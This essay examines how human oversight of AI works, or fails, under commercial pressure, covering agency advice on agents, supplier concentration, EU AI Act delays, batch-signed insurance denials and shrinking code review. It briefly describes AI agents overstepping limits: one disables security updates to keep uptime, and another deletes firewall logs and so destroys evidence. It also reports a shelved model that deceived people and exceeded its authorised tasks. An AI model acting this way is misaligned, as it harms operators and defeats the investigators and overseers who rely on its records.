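ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They say the people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency.

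The agencies' examples show how an agent could do damage while following its instructions. An agent told to maximize a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Another agent has wide access so that it can install software updates on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and an investigator later finds that the evidence is gone. The agencies would require a person to review any request to delete logs before the agent carries it out.

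Practice already differs from the advice. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Some operators may be ignoring the advice, or they may be interpreting low-risk broadly. For example, an operator could easily treat scheduling the cleaning of chlorine sensors as routine office work.

The agencies want AI agents to stop and pass the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain. As with any stop button, the utility must already have chosen a safe state for the pump, and someone must be awake to deal with the problem.

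The restriction to low-risk tasks may not be permanent. In July, ASD (2026) recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more independence and access, but still keeping human approval for actions with serious effects. Neither document includes a figure for how good an agent's record must be before a utility gives it more freedom.

### When many utilities depend on the same supplier

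A utility that sets good limits on its own AI may still share a weakness with every other utility. Suppose 200 waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their AI on a given day. If the failures are independent, about two waterworks lose it each day, and neighbours or contractors can help. If all 200 rent the same model from one company, the average is still two a day, but all 200 lose it together on one day in 100, and no region keeps enough spare operators to cover that.

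Pendleton and colleagues worry about this kind of concentration. Hundreds of billions of dollars of AI investment are going into a handful of companies, and the grid, transport and communications increasingly depend on their products. Data centres in turn need power, water and telecommunications. After a large blackout, a power company might need its AI to restart the grid but have no power to run the AI until the grid is back.

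They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. They want governments and companies to act now, before changing direction becomes too expensive, and compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have faced cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is fairly persuasive, because utilities keep control equipment for decades and adding protection later usually costs more, but it is harder to know how much time governments and companies have.

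Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. ARI (2026) argues that the designation should come with closer coordination between government and companies, more information sharing, and more security research. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) says the group wants CISA to lead the work, but adds that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because other departments already have large roles in AI policy.

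Designation would help protect the supply of AI, but it wouldn't limit how much a utility relies on that supply. It might even encourage reliance by making AI companies seem safer than they are. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky suggests stress-testing AI infrastructure so that one component's failure doesn't bring down the whole system. A utility could usefully test its own reliance by disconnecting its main AI supplier for a day and seeing which other systems stop working.

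Operators can write some protections into their contracts with suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask whether a product can work on site or without a constant internet connection, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features. They also want suppliers to disclose where the underlying models come from. Without that information, a utility might buy a main system and a backup from two companies and discover during an outage that both depend on the same model.

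### From advice to law

Public evidence about incidents doesn't yet show how urgently infrastructure needs stricter rules. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It reports that attackers are using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. This danger is serious, but it differs from a utility trusting its own AI too much. Well-documented cases in which an AI controller's mistake caused a blackout or contaminated a water supply are hard to find. Operators may have been careful, they may not publish their failures, or their logs may not distinguish the AI's actions from other actions.

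Reliability rules were voluntary when the 2003 blackout occurred. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, and the first of their 46 recommendations was to make reliability rules mandatory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The United States made such rules enforceable in 2007, but the agencies' advice on AI is still voluntary.

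The EU AI Act is binding, although its duties for infrastructure have been postponed. These duties apply to AI that serves as a "safety component", a term whose scope isn't always clear. The preamble to the 2024 text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. The Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers health or safety. An AI that sets chlorine doses fits the definition better than the preamble, because a waterworks can't function without dosing. A cautious utility would assume that the duties apply to it. An office agent that plans sensor cleaning would probably fall outside them, even though its mistakes could also lead to a wrong chlorine dose.

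Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act's oversight rules don't prohibit fully automated operation, though where appropriate a high-risk system must have built-in constraints it can't override. A system that protects the grid in milliseconds can therefore comply without anyone approving its actions.

The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but it doesn't require a utility to prove that it could operate without the AI. That duty would have to come from other laws, such as the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities, which requires operators to prepare for disruptions of all kinds. A regulator could use the directive to ask a waterworks to turn its AI off for a night, but it doesn't specifically require this test.

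## Where do the principles conflict with commercial and efficiency pressures?

A waterworks that switches off its AI for a night has to pay people who can run the plant without it. Keeping records and answering to regulators cost money too, but human review of individual decisions is especially expensive because each review adds to the cost.

### What three minutes cost

A hypothetical payments company uses software that decides 10,000 times a day whether to freeze a customer's account on suspicion of fraud. An employee who opens the file and thinks about it needs three minutes per case. Reviewing every decision this way takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. At ten seconds per case, the work takes about 28 hours, and three or four people can do it. If each hour of work costs €40, the daily cost falls from €20,000 to about €1,100, which saves the company about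 €4.7 million over 250 working days.

The formal procedure is the same in both cases. An employee sees every decision and presses a button, and the log records their name. The company can truthfully tell customers that a person approved the freeze, although nobody can read a file in ten seconds.

The time spent reviewing each decision can shrink without any manager choosing to cut it. If a company keeps the same 63 reviewers while the number of decisions doubles every year, the time per case falls from 180 seconds to about 11 in four years.

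Careful review is worth paying for only if it prevents enough harm, and a reviewer can add more errors than they remove. If it prevented 50 wrongful freezes a day, each costing a customer €1,000, it would avoid €50,000 of harm for an extra €18,900, a net gain for the company and its customers combined. But if only 5 per cent of those customers complained and the company compensated only them, the company would save just €2,500 and so lose €16,400 a day on careful review.

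### 1.2 seconds per claim

Health insurers have a further reason to review claims quickly, because they keep the money when they refuse one. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to check some claims. The program had a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program marked the claim for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

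Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 15,000 hours they would have taken at three minutes per claim. Every month, the doctors received a spreadsheet showing how many cases they had cleared.

PXDX was much simpler than today's AI, but the same economics apply. Former executives said that denying a claim after the ordinary review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a cheap claim cost less than that. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. The ordinary review would have cost more than that per claim, so the denials made financial sense only if Cigna skipped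 it.

Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. One patient, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they came after treatment. The documents can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Many may have been correct under the patients' policies, but a doctor can't know whether a denial is correct without opening the file. Two Cigna members later sued in California, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

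### The UnitedHealth case and California's law

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the public insurance for older Americans. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides discussions about care and doesn't decide coverage. But according to the health news site STAT, managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. Such a target may leave employees very little freedom to disagree with the tool, even if they formally have the power to do so.

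The case is still undecided after three years. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The company has since had to hand over internal information, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

Potter was responding to social media posts claiming that the AI had a 90 per cent error rate. The complaint makes the narrower allegation that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals, probably from people with unusually strong cases or determined relatives, so the results don't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

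California has tried to stop insurers from leaving denials to software. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review claims but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Signing denials in batches without opening the files would be very hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the law sets no minimum time for the decision, so an inspector would need to look at how the doctors actually work. The law also wouldn't settle the UnitedHealth case, because federal rules largely govern Medicare Advantage.

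### Twice the code, half the comments

Software companies offer better measurements of what happens when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. Before a company adds new code to a product, a colleague of the author usually reads it and can comment, ask for changes or approve it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

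The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combining the percentages with the growth in volume suggests that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

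The drop in human review didn't cause any obvious damage. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the lost review may therefore have been unnecessary. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss some defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain in five years. The company also had many new projects and unlimited AI budgets, so results may differ elsewhere.

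The chief technology officer measured success by completed changes per engineer, which would have looked just as good if all human review had stopped. He and his colleagues recommend also setting targets for the amount and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without review.

Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the respondents who could compare their experience before and after AI-assisted coding, 42 per cent more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13 per cent felt it less often. Almost half said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

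Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their code reviews, yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up. This may be because people with the heaviest workloads are the ones who turn to AI. The developers rated other measures as more helpful, such as organisational support for review and having authors check their own work before sending it. Authors who submit AI-written code they haven't read save time by leaving the checking to the reviewer, so the second measure returns that burden to the author, who can most easily prevent it.

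### What organisations know about their own oversight

Outside software, the best figures come from surveys. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security and governance. Just 36 per cent said people in their organisation approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. Another 26 per cent said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11 per cent said people step in only after an alert.

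Approving most actions isn't always desirable, so 36 per cent isn't necessarily a bad result. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because auditors and security staff should be among the first to know. A fifth of respondents didn't know how people oversaw AI decisions in their organisation, a fifth didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and 56 per cent didn't know how quickly they could halt a system in a security incident. Some respondents may work in organisations where AI does nothing important, though, and the poll can't show whether the confident answers were right.

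### Why nobody slows down alone

The experts in the Delphi study rated competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks, with a mean of 3.49 out of 5. Competition can discourage careful review. In a hypothetical market of ten competing payments companies, careful review costs each company €4.7 million a year. When one company reviews carefully, there are fewer scandals and people trust the whole industry more. That benefit is worth €8 million, shared equally, so the company that paid for the review gets only €0.8 million of it.

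If only one of the ten companies reviews carefully, it pays €4.7 million and gets back €0.8 million, a loss of €3.9 million. If all ten do, each pays the same amount and gets back €8 million, a gain of €3.3 million. Every manager might therefore want all ten companies to review carefully and still have a good financial reason not to go first. A company that goes first anyway may also have to charge more, which could lose it customers to the other nine.

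Competition can reward care when customers notice it. For example, people avoid airlines that crash. But a customer whose account stays open can't tell whether someone reviewed it for three minutes or ten seconds, and neither can most business customers. A company that has spent €4.7 million on careful review can therefore tell them little that a careless competitor couldn't also claim.

### Sixteen more months

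The EU has postponed binding rules that should solve this problem by making every competitor pay for compliance. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

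In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be none, but less than five months later the Commission proposed a delay. Lobbying probably explains part of this, but the official reasons weren't invented. The Commission had requested technical standards in May 2023 that companies could follow to prove compliance, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. Some governments also hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation argues that starting on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date could justify.

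Opponents replied that the delay leaves people unprotected while companies keep using the systems. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the wider package as a historic retreat on digital rights. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also criticizes the changes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

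The argument about standards is strong for duties such as testing a model's accuracy, where a company may not know which method a regulator will accept. It is weaker for the deployer's duty to assign oversight to someone with training and authority, since a bank doesn't need a technical standard to let an employee overrule a model. The EU postponed both kinds of duty. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money that their slower competitors had not, so they may wait next time.

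Under a less noticed provision, a company that has lawfully sold or put into use at least one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties, provided the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also rewards them for selling early and then leaving the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make the system safer.

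The EU has also narrowed the definition of a safety component, on which the duties for critical infrastructure depend. Under the preamble, the system's intended purpose, as the developer determines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or optimising performance don't count. The developer of a chlorine-dosing system could try to avoid the duties by selling it as a way to save chemicals. A regulator could reply that waterworks add chlorine to keep people from getting ill, so the system's purpose can't be solely to save chemicals.

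### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse some writers and companies of using the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green labels. The phrase reassures people without specifying what the human does or whether their involvement helps.

The law can encourage token human oversight. Because the GDPR's protections cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company can gain by adding a person who changes nothing, though the SCHUFA ruling has weakened this incentive for credit scores. The AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew, would also have excluded systems in which a person played a part. Wilson and colleagues say this gave companies a reason to claim that a person was involved.

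*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common the practice is. The charge fits Cigna's signatures better than it fits the software company, which didn't hide its automated reviews. Some businesses are open about removing people. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. That may be reckless, but its customers know about it.

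A company might also appoint an overseer in good faith who still struggles to do the job. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion column, argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override a system, but that the systems penalise that person. In McClune's account, the model determines what counts as normal correction from a user, who may have to start over. McClune also cites a report that hundreds of OpenAI contractors grade its models' answers, and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If an employer pays for volume, even people hired to check AI output may use AI to do the checking.

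Outsiders could test a claim of human involvement by asking how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they change the result, and how many planted errors they catch. A low rate of changes may mean that the system is very accurate, so it doesn't prove humanwashing by itself. It is much harder to defend when reviewers also spend two seconds on each case and nobody tests whether they catch errors.

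### When review itself does harm

Slow review also harms people. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a day and has 20 reviewers, who each need three minutes per case. They can finish 3,200 in an eight-hour day. After 20 working days, 136,000 people are waiting, and some of them can't pay their rent. If the agency let software approve the clear cases immediately, it would make some mistakes, but it might well do less harm than the delay does. Expense also matters because customers or taxpayers eventually pay for the reviewers.

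Much of the conflict disappears if people review only the decisions that can hurt someone. If the payments company's software clears 9,000 accounts and proposes to freeze 1,000, staff can spend three minutes on each proposed freeze for €2,000 a day. This prevents the same 50 wrongful freezes. It costs €900 more than giving every case ten seconds but saves €2,500 in compensation. The company should still check a sample of the cleared accounts for fraud. California's law similarly restricts AI that denies care but lets insurers approve claims automatically. Cigna defended PXDX as a way to pay claims faster, which would be a good defence of a system that only approved them.

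Good oversight can also make it possible to use AI at all. A large Swedish trial measured the results of using AI with radiologists still involved, which gives hospitals a better reason to let AI reduce the number of scans that two radiologists read. A company that can show how often its staff catch errors could offer its system to a cautious hospital or waterworks that would refuse an untested one. It is unclear how often this happens, because companies seldom publish how much they earned from oversight.

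Commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, despite a very competitive market and plans to release the model in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

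The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short. Safety and commercial interest also partly aligned, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The harder test would be a model that customers loved but that failed on something they couldn't see, while a competitor was about to overtake the company.

### Making careful review pay

Selective review solves the problem for the payments company, which gains nothing from a wrongful freeze, but not for the insurer, which profits from wrongful refusals. An insurer that wrongly refuses 50 claims a day, each worth €1,000, and later pays the 5 per cent of claimants who appeal, keeps €47,500 a day, or nearly €12 million a year. Review would therefore lower its profits even if the reviewers were free and made no mistakes.

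Ordinary liability does little about this. If a court makes the insurer pay only the claims it owed, refusing them costs it nothing beyond legal fees. If one wronged customer in 20 comes forward, each one who does would have to win 20 times the value of the claim before refusing became unprofitable. Class actions help by including people who would never sue over €1,000, but they are slow, as in the UnitedHealth case. A regulator that could fine the insurer €15 million would have to catch it in about four years out of five to make refusing unprofitable.

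| Measure | How it could help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company pays for harm it causes | Most people with small losses never claim |
| Procurement rules | A large buyer can demand evidence of review, and pay for it | The buyer may also want the lowest price |
| Audits | Outsiders can see what customers can't | An auditor may check for signatures and not for thought |
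| Insurance | Companies with weak controls pay higher premiums | Insurers need data on losses, and may refuse cover instead |
| Binding minimum standards | Competitors face the same cost | Companies may meet the letter of the rule; small ones pay more per decision |

Audits seem the most useful addition to liability, procurement and insurance, which all work badly when nobody can tell careful review from careless review. They can be simple. An auditor who checked only for a doctor's signature would have passed every PXDX denial, but one who asked for the monthly spreadsheets could have found the problem in an afternoon. The auditor shouldn't depend on the company for future business, or audit firms will come under the same competitive pressure.

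Insurance is less promising for now. An insurer can price the risk of a factory fire because it has records of thousands of fires, but it has much less data on AI agents misdirecting payments. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion might make a company more careful, since it would bear its own losses, but it could also leave the people harmed with a claim against a company that can't pay.

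Procurement is quicker to change than law. A city that buys a benefits system can require the supplier to provide complete logs and let the city plant errors, and it can budget for three minutes of review per refusal. These measures help only if the city wants careful decisions. An Australian government designed Robodebt for itself, so a stricter contract with a supplier wouldn't have stopped it.

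Binding standards most directly address the problem facing the ten payments companies, because no company then loses by going first. Much depends on what the standard measures. If a regulator required three minutes per case, some employees would open the file and do something else until the time was up. A requirement to catch a certain share of planted errors, without overturning too many correct decisions, would be harder to meet without actually reviewing cases. It would also let companies with better software or better-trained staff spend less time on each case, so companies could compete to make good review cheaper.
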